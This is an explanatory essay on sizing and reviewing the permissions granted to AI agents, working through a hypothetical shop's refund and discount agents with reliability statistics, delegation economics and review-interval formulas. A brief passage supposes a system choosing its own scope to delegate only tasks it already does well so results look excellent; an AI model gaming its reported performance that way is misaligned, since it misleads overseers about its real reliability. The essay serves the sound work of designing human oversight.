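Old evidence can still support a claim about new conditions if the assessor has reason to think they are no harder. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has completed 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles there to support the same claim. It needs 19 million if the assessor is 99% certain, and 170 million at 80%. The last figure is more than twice as many miles as in the first city because the assessor's strong prior confidence was about that city and only partly carries over.

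*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a similar example for vehicles moving to a less demanding environment, with 90% confidence that the new environment is no worse than the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new environment, the assessor's confidence that the safety target is met is 0.844 with no earlier record and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old environment. More scenarios from the old environment add almost nothing, because they cannot remove the doubt about whether the two environments are alike.

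A clean record is also weaker evidence when its cases aren't independent. If 2,000 of the agent's 3,000 refunds were for the same faulty kettle, the shop has mostly seen it handle one kind of complaint. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when test results may be correlated, more clean tests can eventually reduce a conservative assessor's confidence, unless the system might be free of faults. The reason is that a very long clean run can also be a sign that the tests were all much alike.

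### Easy claims first

A cautious shop would probably start the agent on simple claims and leave the awkward ones to staff, which seems to be common practice. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed and interviewed practitioners, found that teams deploy unreliable agents by tightly restricting what the agents can do and where. Errors became more common as tasks became more complex, and people often checked the complex cases.

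Suppose one claim in ten is hard, and an incompetent agent makes serious errors only on hard claims, in one of every 200. On the full mix, that is the usual one in 2,000. Now suppose staff keep most of the hard claims, so that the agent's 100 refunds a day include only one hard one. An incompetent agent would then average one serious error every 200 days. After 60 clean days, the shop's belief that the agent is competent should be 0.57, but if it counts them as 6,000 ordinary refunds, it will get 0.95. If it then switches the agent to the full mix as a result, an incompetent agent will average one serious error every 20 days.

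The shop can avoid this by keeping a separate count for each kind of claim. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists do the same when they apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients, such as age groups. The agent has handled 60 hard claims without an error, so its error rate on hard claims could still be 1 in 20. Its record on easy claims is still good evidence for letting it continue with those.

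A random sample of hard claims would settle the matter faster. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a pilot for choosing when to release an AI's answers without human review. The pilot assigns candidate release thresholds to tasks at random, has experts mark the answers that pass, and judges each threshold by the answers it would release. The shop could similarly give the agent randomly chosen hard claims and have staff check each decision before any money moves. If staff choose the claims themselves, they will tend to pick ones that look safe.

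The same bias can arise when somebody optimises the scope. In *Minimal Oversight*, a theory of how much autonomy to give AI systems and how long they can run between interventions, Azevedo (2026) notes that a system free to choose its own scope may delegate only the few tasks the agent already does well. The results would look excellent, but most of the work would remain undone. Azevedo's remedy is to require a minimum coverage of the tasks.

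### Errors that surface late

The example so far assumes that the shop hears about every serious error on the day it happens. Suppose instead that it takes 30 days, because the shop discovers fraud only when it reconciles its accounts. After 30 days without a reported error, nothing could have surfaced yet, so the belief should still be 0.5. After 60 such days, the shop has 30 days' worth of evidence, and the belief should be 0.82 rather than 0.95.

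The delay also raises the expected loss from an incompetent agent from $6,667 to about $15,300, because the agent keeps working for a month after its first serious error. At a belief of 0.5, the full permission goes from a gain of $1,667 to a loss of about $2,650, and the cut-off belief rises from 0.4 to 0.6. At that belief of 0.5, the shop should refuse the permission if news of an error takes longer than about ten days to arrive. If the loss from each error is capped at $4,000, the shop could still grant the permission, which would be worth about $1,700 even with the 30-day delay.

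Some errors never surface. A customer whose honest claim the agent refuses will complain within hours, but one who is paid for a false claim has good reason to keep quiet. The shop's complaints file is therefore a fair record of wrongful refusals but a very poor one of wrongful payments. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask of any report of zero harm how thoroughly anyone looked for it, and how many patients were followed and for how long. If the shop detects only half of all serious errors, it needs 120 clean days to learn as much as it would from 60 if it detected them all.

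The share of the record that someone has checked matters for the same reason. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report that they have had no burglary with one where only 10% do. Neither set of reports proves that there were no burglaries, but the first comes much closer. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators advise against estimating how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in. They prefer the rule of three, applied to the number of patients studied. For the shop, *n* should be the number of refunds that somebody has checked, or that are old enough for an error to have come to light.

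### Errors that staff catch

If staff check the agent's decisions and correct them before any money moves, customers get good decisions and the shop may conclude that the agent is good. Azevedo calls this masking. Let *s* be the agent's own success rate and *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch. The success rate after correction is *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, and the masking index is that rate divided by *s*. In Azevedo's example, *s* is 0.667 and reviewers catch 70% of errors, so the corrected rate is 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90. The index is 0.90 ÷ 0.667 = 1.35, which means the agent's success rate looks 35% higher than it is without correction.

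Half of that gap comes from how Azevedo calculates the score. The agent in the example succeeds 80% of the time, but its score is lower because the example assumes that old evidence fades towards zero. Using the true success rate would give a corrected figure of 0.94 and an index of 1.175.

The index is also a poor guide when errors are rare, as they are for the refund agent. If an agent handles 1,999 refunds out of 2,000 correctly and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, the shop sees only 30% of those errors. Yet the masking index is 1.00035, which looks like no masking. Comparing error rates instead of success rates makes the masking clear, because the agent's own error rate is 3.3 times the rate after correction in both examples.

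With these reviewers, an incompetent agent in the shop would cause a loss every 67 days on average, instead of every 20. It would have a 41% chance of going 60 days without a loss, so 60 days without one should raise the shop's belief that the agent is competent from 0.5 to 0.71. If the shop forgets to account for the reviewers, it will raise that belief to 0.95 and may decide that it no longer needs them. Without them, an incompetent agent's errors would cost $500 a day instead of $150.

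The shop can avoid masking by logging the agent's original decision as well as the corrected one, as Azevedo recommends. Each serious error that staff catch then counts as an incident, even though it cost nothing. With immediate checks and a complete log of the errors they find, the shop would learn at least 70% as fast as if it let every error through, while paying for only 30% of them. In Azevedo's simulations, a rule that relied on corrected results alone gave agents 36% too much authority. The simulations share the theory's assumptions, so they are better evidence that masking can mislead such a rule than of how badly it would mislead one in a real business.

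The agent's own error rate is harder to observe than the error rate after correction. If staff check only refunds that seem suspicious, they may find only the obvious errors, and the shop will overestimate the share they catch. Zhao and colleagues found similar problems with the records of human drivers taking over from self-driving cars. Drivers sometimes intervene when there is no danger, and sometimes miss a danger that ends without harm. As the car improves, they may also trust it more and pay less attention. Takeovers could therefore become rarer because the car is better or because the driver is less watchful.

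The shop can tell the two apart by adding some deliberately wrong approvals to the staff's queue, with payment blocked. If staff catch 14 out of 20, they are catching about 70%, so seven corrections of the agent's own errors in a month suggest that it made about ten. If they catch only seven out of 20, the same seven corrections suggest that it made about twenty.

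## When a permission should have an end date

Suppose the shop sees every serious error immediately and at no cost, and the refund agent never changes. Then a permission worth granting needs no end date. It becomes more valuable with each day that passes without a serious error, and the shop ends it when the first one occurs, whenever that is.

An end date does harm in this case, because the shop expects to lose money in the early weeks and earn it back later. From a starting belief of 0.5, the open-ended permission is worth $1,667. A non-renewable 90-day term gives up everything the agent would have earned after day 90, which is worth about $2,020 at the outset, so the gain becomes a loss of about $350. A non-renewable term would have to last 110 days to break even.

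A permission should therefore have an end date only when there is a reason for one. There is a reason when checks are burdensome, when the agent changes over time, when the evidence comes from successes, when the people running a trial want it to go on for too long, or when the principal may stop paying attention. These reasons call for different kinds of end date.

### Learning from successes

Suppose the shop lets another agent negotiate discounts with suppliers. The agent does little damage if it is bad at this, but it takes up staff time and tries the suppliers' patience. A good agent lands an average of 0.2 deals a day, or one every five days, and a poor one lands 0.1. The shop starts with a belief of 0.5 that the agent is good, and its cut-off belief is 0.2.

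A day without a deal is now bad news, because a good agent would have been more likely to land one. After *t* days without a deal, the odds that the agent is good have shrunk by a factor of e^(−0.1*t*). They start at 1, and a belief of 0.2 is odds of 0.25, so the belief meets the cut-off when

e^(−0.1*t*) = 0.25, or *t* = ln 4 ÷ 0.1 = 13.9 days.

A deal doubles the odds, since a good agent is twice as likely as a poor one to land a deal on any given day. That is worth another ln 2 ÷ 0.1 = 6.9 days. If the agent lands deals on days 6 and 12 and then no more, its permission develops like this:

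| Day | Event | Belief afterwards | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permission starts | 0.50 | Day 13.9 |
| 6 | First deal | 0.52 | Day 20.8 |
| 12 | Second deal | 0.55 | Day 27.7 |
| 27.7 | No third deal | 0.20 | Permission ends |

To keep its permission, the agent has to average about one deal every 6.9 days. A poor agent cannot keep this up and lasts 45 days on average. A good agent usually gets further ahead of the deadline over time, but has a one in four chance of eventually losing its permission through a run of bad luck. A fixed term of 45 days would let a poor agent work for just as long, but would also stop every good agent.

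Some permissions produce both good and bad news. Hörner and Skrzypacz show that if good news from a good agent would come sooner than bad news from a bad one, the belief that the agent is good falls while nothing happens, and if the bad news would come sooner, it rises. Suppose a poor negotiating agent also offends a supplier beyond repair once every 20 days on average, while a good one never does. A week without news then lowers the belief less, because the absence of disasters is some evidence that the agent is good. With the same cut-off, the first deadline doubles to 27.7 days and each deal adds 13.9 days. If poor agents caused such disasters more than once every ten days on average, quiet days would raise the belief, and the permission would no longer need a deadline.

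### People who want to carry on

So far the shop has decided for itself when to stop. Often, though, the person running a trial knows more about it than the person paying for it, and is keener to continue. Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, works out what the person paying, called the principal, should do. Guo calls the person running the trial the agent, but "experimenter" avoids confusion with the AI agent. The experimenter has a private opinion of the project's prospects and values successes more than the principal does. Both see every success. The principal cannot pay the experimenter to be candid, and can only limit what the experimenter may do.

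The conflict is easiest to see when a single success proves that the project is good. If successes from a good project arrive at a rate λ and the future is discounted at a rate *r*, Guo gives the belief at which each party would stop as

*r* ÷ (*r* + (λ + *r*)η),

where η is the net benefit of a good project divided by the return given up to try it. Take λ = 0.1 and *r* = 0.01 a day. A principal with η = 1 would stop at a belief of 0.083, which takes 24 days without a success from a starting belief of 0.5. An experimenter with η = 2, perhaps because a success would also bring a promotion, would stop at 0.043, after 31 days.

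The principal would like to allow longer trials for projects with better prospects, but can't rely on asking the experimenter, because a pessimistic one would claim to be optimistic to get more time. Guo proves that, under a condition on how experimenters' opinions are distributed, the best rule ignores such claims. The principal picks a starting belief, updates it from the public record, and gives the experimenter complete freedom until that belief falls to a cut-off. In practice this is a deadline that moves later with each success, like the one for the discount agent.

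The rule uses some of the experimenter's private knowledge, since a pessimistic experimenter will give up before the deadline without being told to. But pessimists still continue longer than the principal would like, and the most optimistic experimenters have to stop too soon.

The principal has no reason to regret the deadline when it arrives. Everyone still going is fairly optimistic, but the principal cannot tell who has the best grounds for it, and stopping is right on average. According to Hörner and Skrzypacz, a principal who could decide afresh at every moment would therefore follow the same rule. This is not true of deadlines in general. Honryo (2026), in *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence*, models a decision-maker who judges a candidate while weaker candidates gradually drop out, and finds that the decision-maker is worse off imposing a deadline without being committed to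 it.

### Who wants the agent to keep its permission?

The experimenter could be the team that uses the AI agent, the vendor that sells it or the model itself, but the team fits Guo's description best. The purchasing team may know that two of the suppliers had already planned to cut their prices. It gets the credit for a discount, while the rest of the company shares the consequences of annoying suppliers. It can also switch the agent off at any time. The finance department can therefore set a sliding deadline and leave the team alone until then, without asking how confident it is.

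A vendor also has private information from its own tests and its other customers. But if it collects a monthly fee and loses nothing when the agent fails, it will never volunteer to stop. The shop then can't learn anything about the agent's prospects from the vendor's willingness to continue, and should set the deadline based on its own belief about them.

The model is the weakest candidate because it normally does not decide when to abandon a trial, and it is unclear whether it gains anything from a longer one. If it starts each negotiation afresh, it may be closer to the workers in *Dynamic Delegation*, a model by Zhong and a co-author, who each last for one period and so have less reason to experiment than their long-lived principal. It might send every supplier the same safe letter, although the shop would learn more if it tried something new. A manager who is about to change jobs may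 behave similarly. A deadline would not help, because there is already too little experimenting. A minimum trial period might, but the principal would have to stick to it. Hörner and Skrzypacz note that when the experimenter prefers to stop early, the best contract in Guo's model requires commitment.

Guo's rule also needs successes that both sides can see. If the purchasing team reports its own deals, it can extend the deadline by counting discounts the suppliers would have given anyway. The shop should count only deals it can check against earlier prices.

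*Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021) considers the case where the evidence is private. In its model, the experimenter wants to invest in a project at once, while the principal wants to wait for good news that only the experimenter can see. If claiming good news led to immediate investment, the experimenter would claim it on the first day. The principal therefore delays investment after good news is reported, with a shorter delay for later reports. For example, investment might come five days after news reported today, but four and a half days after news reported tomorrow. Waiting a day to learn more then delays investment by only half a day.

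The principal may also set a date on which to invest even without good news, because a longer period of learning requires longer delays throughout. The shop could use such a scheme while a vendor tests an agent on its own premises, though the deadline would start a permission rather than end one. The shop needs the scheme less than Escobar and Zhang's principal does, because it can revoke a permission that turns out badly, while their principal cannot reverse an investment.

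### When nobody is watching

Now return to the refund agent, and suppose that the manager responsible for it leaves and nobody takes over. From then on, nobody will notice an incident. If the permission lapses, staff handle the refunds again, which is worth zero by definition. If it continues until the job ends, it is worth

($500*p* − $400) ÷ 0.01 = $50,000*p* − $40,000.

As in any shop that never learns of serious errors, an unattended permission has positive value only if the belief is above 0.8. The agent passes that level after 28 clean days, and after 60 the permission is worth about $7,600. On these figures, the permission should lapse by default for the first 28 clean days and continue by default after that.

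Only days when somebody was watching count towards the 28. If the manager checked the agent for ten days and then forgot about it, the belief on day 100 is still 0.62, because the 90 unwatched days provide no evidence.

The calculation so far favours continuation too much, because it assumes that nobody would ever notice a lapse. In practice, staff would find the refunds back in their own queue and ask why, whereas they would have no reason to check an agent that kept running and making errors. Suppose somebody takes five days to trace the cause and restart the agent, then monitors it properly from then on. A lapse is now the better default until the belief reaches 0.986, which takes 85 clean days. If the agent is competent, the lapse costs the shop only $500 in lost savings, and somebody is monitoring the agent again.

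The length of a permission's term limits how much damage a forgotten agent can do. With a 30-day term, an incompetent agent that everyone forgets immediately after a renewal costs the shop at most $12,000 on average, compared with $40,000 if the permission never expires. A shorter term would reduce the loss further, but people who have to renew permissions too often tend to approve them without checking.

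### Should the standard fall as a trial drags on?

People may be tempted to lower the standard for passing a trial when it has been long and inconclusive. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) shows when the party granting approval should do this. In the paper, a regulator decides whether to approve a drug, while the company that makes it runs the trials, bears most of the cost and can give up at any time. If the regulator could run the trials itself, it would keep the same standard of evidence throughout.

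When a company can quit a trial, the regulator does better to lower the standard for approval, but only when the results reach a new low and the company would otherwise quit. The regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the company going, and doesn't raise it again if the results recover. If the results fall far enough, it lets the company quit. The regulator never lowers the standard just because time has passed, but drugs that take a long time to win approval are still more likely to be bad, because more of them passed a lower standard.

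Whether the shop should lower its cut-off depends on who pays for the trial. A vendor running a free pilot may leave after a bad month, so the shop might reasonably accept a slightly weaker record to keep learning at the vendor's expense. It should remember later that this agent passed an easier test. When the shop bears the losses itself, as it does with the refund agent, it doesn't need to keep anyone else interested and should leave its cut-off where it is.

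McClellan also considers the case where companies have private information about their drugs, and the regulator may offer the more confident ones a fast track with a lower initial standard. If the results then fall to a set level, the trial continues, but the company loses the fast track and has to meet a higher standard. A company that doubts its drug thinks it more likely to lose the fast track, so it is less tempted to feign confidence. The shop could make a similar offer to a confident vendor. It would lift the refund cap early, but a single serious error would restore the cap and lengthen the clean record needed to lift it again. Like the fast track, the uncapped permission would end because of evidence rather than on a set date.

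### Should a better agent get a longer term?

If a task may be impossible, a better agent can deserve less time to attempt it. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, study a project that may or may not be feasible, where one success completes it. Let β be the starting probability that it is feasible, λ the chance that the agent succeeds in a given period if it is, and *c* the cost of a period's work as a share of the value of success. Ignoring rounding, the best number of periods to allow is

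1 + ln[(*c* ÷ (λ − *c*)) × ((1 − β) ÷ β)] ÷ ln(1 − λ).

Suppose the shop asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier of boxes. There is a 50% chance that one exists, and each week of searching costs a twentieth of what finding it would be worth. An agent with a 12% chance of finding it each week, if it exists, should get three weeks. One with a 20% chance should get five, one with a 50% chance four, and one with an 80% chance only two. Up to a point, a better agent should get more time because each week of its work is worth more. But if a very good agent fails for two weeks, there is probably no cheaper supplier.

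The discount agent is different because the shop doubts the agent rather than the task. The shop should therefore decide whether a lack of success would count against the agent or the task. If it would count against the task, a better agent will not help much.

Halac and colleagues also study a principal who can pay for success but cannot observe the agent's ability or effort. Every optimal contract still has a finite end date. The date is right for an able agent but often too early for a less able one, because the principal shortens the weaker agent's contract to discourage able agents from posing as weak ones. A principal who can observe either ability or effort has no such reason to shorten it. A shop that pays a vendor by results could therefore avoid ending the search too early if it had a full log of the agent's work.

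### A short first term

A common arrangement for people is a short first contract followed by a longer one. Poutvaara, Takalo and Wagener (2017), in *The Optimal Duration of Contracts*, find that this is best in some conditions but not in others. Their principal needs one agent at a time and can choose from a large pool, of which a share μ are able. An agent has to make a fresh effort, costing *c*, at the start of each contract. An able agent who does so provides a good service with probability *p*, worth *v* a day to the principal. The principal renews the contract after a success and otherwise hires somebody new. The first contract should be as short as possible, and later ones longer, if

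(1 − μ)*p*²*v* > 4*c*δ,

where δ is the discount rate.

Suppose an able agent's service is worth $100 a day and succeeds in 90% of contracts, each new contract costs the vendor $500 of effort, and δ is 1% a day. The condition then holds if fewer than about three-quarters of the available agents are able. When able agents are rarer than that, the first contract is mainly a test, and the principal wants the result quickly. When they are more common, and contracts are worth offering at all, the first and later contracts should be equally long, because the principal pays nothing during the first contract and so has less reason to hurry through it.

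If every contract must have the same length and pay, as in elected politics, the best length is a compromise. With δ at 1% a day, the best length is always less than 69 days, and it gets shorter as the service becomes more valuable. A company that applies one renewal period to all its AI agents makes a similar compromise, and reviews its proven agents more often than it would otherwise need to.

These results depend on the principal being unable to dismiss an agent during a contract. Poutvaara and colleagues acknowledge that a principal who could do so would replace a failed agent immediately and keep a successful one permanently, much like the shop with no end date. The case for a short first term is therefore strongest when the shop can't act until the term ends, for instance because it has signed a fixed contract with a vendor, or when it examines the work only at the end. Their model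 also treats poor service as worthless rather than harmful. If an incompetent refund agent loses the shop $400 a day, the shop has more reason to keep the first term short.

### Interrupted work and lost investment

An end date can interrupt useful work. The discount agent's deadline might fall during a negotiation, leaving a supplier who has just made an offer without a reply. The shop can avoid most of these interruptions by treating the deadline as the last day for the agent to start negotiations. Staff can then finish the open ones or approve each of the agent's remaining steps.

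A lapse can also leave nobody to do the job. Suppose the shop's staff no longer know how to handle refunds, and each day without the agent costs $1,000 in lost customers. If restarting the agent takes five days, a lapse is the better default only for about the first 34 clean days, instead of the first 85. The risk of interruption is therefore a good reason to stop using automatic lapses sooner, but not to skip them in the first month. A reminder a week before the end date would prevent many interruptions, if somebody is still there to read it.

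The other objection is that nobody will invest in an agent that may soon lose its permission. Very short contracts are indeed expensive in Poutvaara and colleagues' model. With the figures above, the vendor needs at least $22 a day to make the effort worthwhile under 69-day contracts, but about $65 a day under ten-day ones, partly because it must spend the $500 again for each contract. That assumption suits an advertising campaign or an exhibition better than a refund agent, whose connection to the payment system still works after a renewal.

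Uncertainty about whether a good record will lead to renewal discourages investment in the refund agent. Suppose connecting it costs $1,000, which reduces the value of the permission from $1,667 to $667. If the shop is certain to renew after 90 clean days, the end date doesn't reduce that value further. If the shop might refuse, connecting the agent is worthwhile only if the chance of refusal is below about one in three. The shop can avoid discouraging the investment by publishing the conditions for renewal at the start and keeping to them.

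Poutvaara and colleagues describe evidence from other kinds of contract as scarce, but cite studies of coal, gas, franchise and baseball contracts in which length depended on the gains from the relationship, the difficulty of observing effort and the need for flexibility. They also discuss "evergreen" contracts, which run indefinitely until one side gives notice. Once the refund agent has a long enough record, the shop could replace the fixed term with an evergreen permission for as long as the agent and its work stay the same. The team could then plan on keeping the agent, and the shop could still stop it on the day of an incident.

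## How long to wait between reviews

Some faults are found only when somebody looks for them. Suppose the supplier updates the refund agent's model, and the agent starts refunding a $10 delivery charge that the shop's rules exclude. Customers don't complain about the extra $10, so at 100 refunds a day, the shop loses $1,000 a day until a review finds the fault.

Even an agent with an excellent record can develop a fault like this. Suppose it happens once every 500 days on average. A review costs $400 in staff time and always finds the fault, which staff then fix the same day. The shop now expects to keep the agent for years, so we can ignore discounting.

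### The square-root rule

Let *c* be the cost of a review, *h* the chance that a fault starts on a given day, *d* the damage per day until somebody discovers it, and *T* the number of days between reviews. Reviews cost *c*/*T* a day. A fault is about equally likely to start at any point between two reviews, so it lasts *T*/2 days on average and does *d* · *T*/2 of damage. The total cost per day is therefore about

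*c*/*T* + *h* · *d* · *T*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its slope, −*c*/*T*² + *h* · *d*/2, is zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(*h* · *d*)).

With *c* = $400, *h* = 0.002 and *d* = $1,000, the best interval is 20 days:

| Days between reviews | Cost of reviews per day | Cost of faults per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | $1 | $401 |
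| 10 | $40 | $10 | $50 |
| 20 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| 30 | $13 | $30 | $43 |
| 90 | $4 | $90 | $94 |

The agent saves the shop $100 a day, so reviews every 20 days leave a net gain of $60 a day. Quarterly reviews leave less than $6 a day, and daily reviews result in a net loss of $301 a day. The agent is worth having only if reviews are between about 4 and 96 days apart.

The rule comes from engineers' work on equipment such as safety valves and early-warning systems, which can fail without anybody noticing. Munford (1976), in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure*, traces it to a 1960 paper by Barlow and Hunter. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan followed in 1963 with a general theory that also covers faults whose rate changes over time. When the rate is constant, equal intervals are best, because a clean review puts the shop back in the position it was in after the previous one.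 (This assumes that nobody times a fraud around the review dates.)

When equipment wears out and its fault rate rises, the best intervals between inspections usually get shorter. In an example from *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on maintenance, the first inspection comes after 206 units of time and the second 102 later, and by the fourteenth the gap is down to 47. The chapter also notes that the square-root rule has the same form as a classic formula for how often a warehouse should reorder stock, with the cost of placing an order replacing the cost of a review.

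The square-root formula is a close approximation when faults are rare. The exact condition for a constant fault rate is e^(*hT*) − 1 − *hT* = *hc*/*d*, which gives the shop a review interval of 19.9 days.

### What a wrong interval costs

If the shop uses an interval *k* times the best one, its daily cost is (*k* + 1/*k*)/2 times the minimum. An interval 50% too long adds only 8% to the daily cost, and one that is half or twice the best adds 25%. An interval ten days too long costs the shop an extra $3 a day, while one ten days too short costs an extra $10 a day.

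The shop can therefore choose an interval that is easy to administer. If the permission lasts 90 days and the shop reviews it every 20 days, the latest review will be ten days old when the renewal is due. Reviewing every 18 days would cost an extra 22 cents a day, but the fifth review would fall on the renewal date.

Rough methods also do well in harder cases. In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) compared the best possible schedule with three simpler approximations for equipment with a rising fault rate. All three came within 0.5% of the lowest cost, and Kaio and Osaki recommend using whichever is handiest.

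The estimates in the rule do not have to be accurate either. If the true fault rate is four times what the shop believes, the shop will wait twice as long as it should between reviews and pay 25% more than necessary. Much larger errors cost far more. Suppose the shop assumes that a fault would affect one refund a day, when it would affect all 100. It will put the damage at $10 a day instead of $1,000 and review every 200 days, at a cost of $202 a day. That is five times the minimum and twice what the agent saves.

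A shop that is unsure of the fault rate should use the average of its estimates, weighted by probability, which may be well above the most likely one. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is one fault every 500 days and a 10% chance that it is one every 50 days, the average is 0.0038 faults a day and the interval falls to 14.5 days.

A shop with no idea of the fault rate could plan for the worst case instead. Munford describes Derman's 1961 method for limiting the cost no matter when the fault starts. For a 90-day term, it calls for 21 reviews, the first after 8.3 days and each later gap 0.4 days shorter than the one before. A fault and the reviews leading up to its discovery then cost the shop at most about $8,700, compared with $21,600 if it reviews every 20 days. But the average cost is about $99 a day, almost as much as the agent saves, so even a poor guess at the fault rate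 is better than none.

The rule also assumes that a fault does the same damage every day, a case for which *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives an explicit solution. But word of an overgenerous refund agent might spread, increasing the daily damage. Suppose that damage starts small and grows by $100 each day the fault lasts. The best interval is then 18 days, hardly different from before, though quarterly reviews would cost $274 a day instead of $94.

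### When a review can miss the fault

Reviewers who look at a sample of refunds may not notice the delivery charge. Let *b* be the chance that a review misses a fault that is there. After the first review, the fault lasts an average of *b*/(1 − *b*) further intervals, so the average time to discovery rises from *T*/2 to (*T*/2) · (1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*). The best interval, which Kaio and Osaki derive in a more general form, becomes

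*T* = √(2*c*(1 − *b*)/(*h* · *d* · (1 + *b*))).

If reviews catch only half of the faults, the cheapest interval falls from 20 days to 11.5, and the cost rises from $40 a day to $69. Keeping the 20-day interval would cost $80 a day.

Improving the review may be better. It would be worth paying up to $1,200 for a review that caught every fault, three times the price of one that catches half. If it costs more than $1,200, the shop does better with frequent, cheaper reviews.

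A clean result is also less reassuring when reviews can miss faults, because the agent may already have one. Kaio and Osaki find that the first interval should then be longer than the later ones. In one of their examples, with a 10% chance that a review misses a fault, the first review comes after 15.1 units of time and the rest are 13.4 apart.

All of this assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the fault. If half of all faults are of a kind reviewers never look for, reviewing more often won't catch them. The faults that reviews can find are then only half as common as the shop thought, so the best interval is longer, at 28 days. The shop can test for this by planting known errors of different kinds. If reviewers always miss the same kind, the shop needs to change what they check.

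The shop may also find a fault without knowing when it started. Munford considers a factory that has to scrap or rework everything it has made since the last clean inspection, including items made before the fault. If the shop has to pay $1,000 for every day since its last clean review, the average cost of a fault doubles. The best interval falls to 14 days, and the total cost rises to $57 a day. A log detailed enough to date the fault would therefore save the shop about $17 a day.

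### Costly information and the length of agreements

Economists came to the same trade-off by asking why people sign agreements that last several periods and then end. Harris and Holmstrom (1987), in *On the Duration of Agreements*, model a borrower and a lender who both live forever, so neither death nor retirement forces their agreements to end. The paper shows that the cost of acquiring information can explain why agreements run for more than one period but not indefinitely.

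If checking a borrower's position cost nothing, a lender could check every day and adjust the terms to match. If each check is expensive, it makes sense to leave the terms alone until the last check is so out of date that a new one is worth paying for. The shop's 20-day interval comes from the same comparison. If a review cost $1,600 instead of $400, the best interval would be 40 days.

A long interval can therefore mean that the principal finds the agent hard to check, not that it trusts the agent. Even at the best interval, the total cost is √(2*chd*) a day, which equals the agent's $100 daily saving when a review costs $2,500. If reviews cost more than that, no interval makes the permission worthwhile.

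Greater uncertainty can favour either shorter or longer intervals. Poutvaara and colleagues describe early theories in which uncertainty shortens contracts because the terms go out of date sooner. They contrast these with Harris and Holmstrom's argument that uncertainty may favour longer contracts by making information more expensive to gather and process. They also cite a 2001 study by Wallace that found no clear relationship. In the square-root rule, the result depends on whether the cost of faults or the cost of reviews rises more. If the refund agent becomes twice as likely to develop a fault but its work becomes four times as expensive to review, the best interval lengthens from 20 days to 28.

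Real lenders often renegotiate before the end date. Roberts (2014), in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, finds that each renegotiation of a loan significantly changes its price, maturity, amount and conditions. The timing of renegotiation depends on the financial health of both parties and on uncertainty about the borrower's credit quality. A shop could treat its regular interval as the longest it will wait, and review the agent's permissions earlier if something happens.

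### Confidence lengthens the interval and drift limits it

So far we have assumed that the shop knows the fault rate. In practice it will learn about the rate from its reviews, and several clean reviews in a row are a reason to wait longer before the next one.

Suppose half of all agents like this one are robust and never develop the fault, while the other half are fragile and develop it every 250 days on average. The average rate is still 0.002 a day, so the first interval is still about 20 days. Each clean review then makes it less likely that the agent is fragile. If the shop puts its current estimate of the fault rate into the square-root rule each time, the interval grows:

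| Days confirmed clean | Chance that the agent is fragile | Next interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20 days |
| 250 | 0.27 | 27 days |
| 500 | 0.12 | 41 days |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 105 days |

If the agent and its work never changed, the interval would keep growing indefinitely, though only days that a review has covered would count.

But agents and their work change. Suppose that once every 1,000 days on average, an update turns a robust agent into a fragile one without the shop knowing. Each clean review still lowers the chance that the agent is fragile, but that chance now rises between reviews. The two effects balance when the chance is 0.25, and the interval levels off at 28 days. Even after ten clean years, the shop should still review every 28 days, because most of that record describes the agent as it was before recent updates.

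In this example, the estimated fault rate cannot settle below the rate at which robust agents become fragile. The longest sensible interval therefore depends on how quickly the agent changes, and a good record only determines how soon the shop reaches it. To lengthen the interval further, the shop has to slow the changes, for instance by paying its supplier to keep running the same version of the model. If the shop can see when a change happens, it can also review the agent straight afterwards.

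### Autonomy time

Quality can also decline gradually. For this case, Azevedo proposes a measure called autonomy time, the expected time a system can run without human intervention before its quality falls below the required level.

Suppose the refund agent also writes each customer a short explanation of its decision. The shop requires 70% of these explanations to be good. With the present model and checks, at most 80% could be, which Azevedo would call the quality ceiling. Azevedo also subtracts a penalty for complexity, because a system that makes more choices as it works is harder to oversee. Complexity is measured in bits, and a choice between two equally likely routes counts as one bit. In Azevedo's simulations, each bit lowered quality by about 0.02, so an agent that makes two such choices has a penalty of about 0.04.

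What remains is the buffer, the amount of quality the system can lose before it falls below the requirement. Autonomy time is the buffer divided by the drift rate. If quality falls by 0.002 a day,

autonomy time = (0.80 − 0.70 − 0.04) ÷ 0.002 = 0.06 ÷ 0.002 = 30 days.

Under the formula, halving the drift would extend the wait between reviews from 30 days to 60, while removing one of the agent's two choices would alone extend it to 40. If the shop raised its requirement to 77%, the buffer would be negative and no review interval could sustain the required quality. The shop would then need a better agent or better correction.

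Autonomy time is much more sensitive to bad estimates than the square-root rule is. The buffer is a small difference between larger numbers, so an error of 0.02 in the ceiling, a fortieth of its value, changes the answer to 20 or 40 days, depending on the direction of the error. The drift rate is also hard to measure. To tell a fall of six percentage points from chance, a reviewer would have to read roughly 400 explanations from the beginning of the period and another 400 from the end. These would have to be the agent's original drafts, because staff corrections would mask the decline.

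A more serious problem with using autonomy time as a review interval is that it is an average, and more than half of all runs fall below the requirement before it. Azevedo sets the minimum frequency of human intervention at once per autonomy time, and models quality as a steady decline with random ups and downs. A few lucky runs last far longer than the rest and raise the average. If the random part of the shop's quality typically moves by half a percentage point a day, 59% of runs will have fallen below 70% by day 30. To keep the chance of falling below 70% before a review under 10%, the shop has to review after about 15 days.

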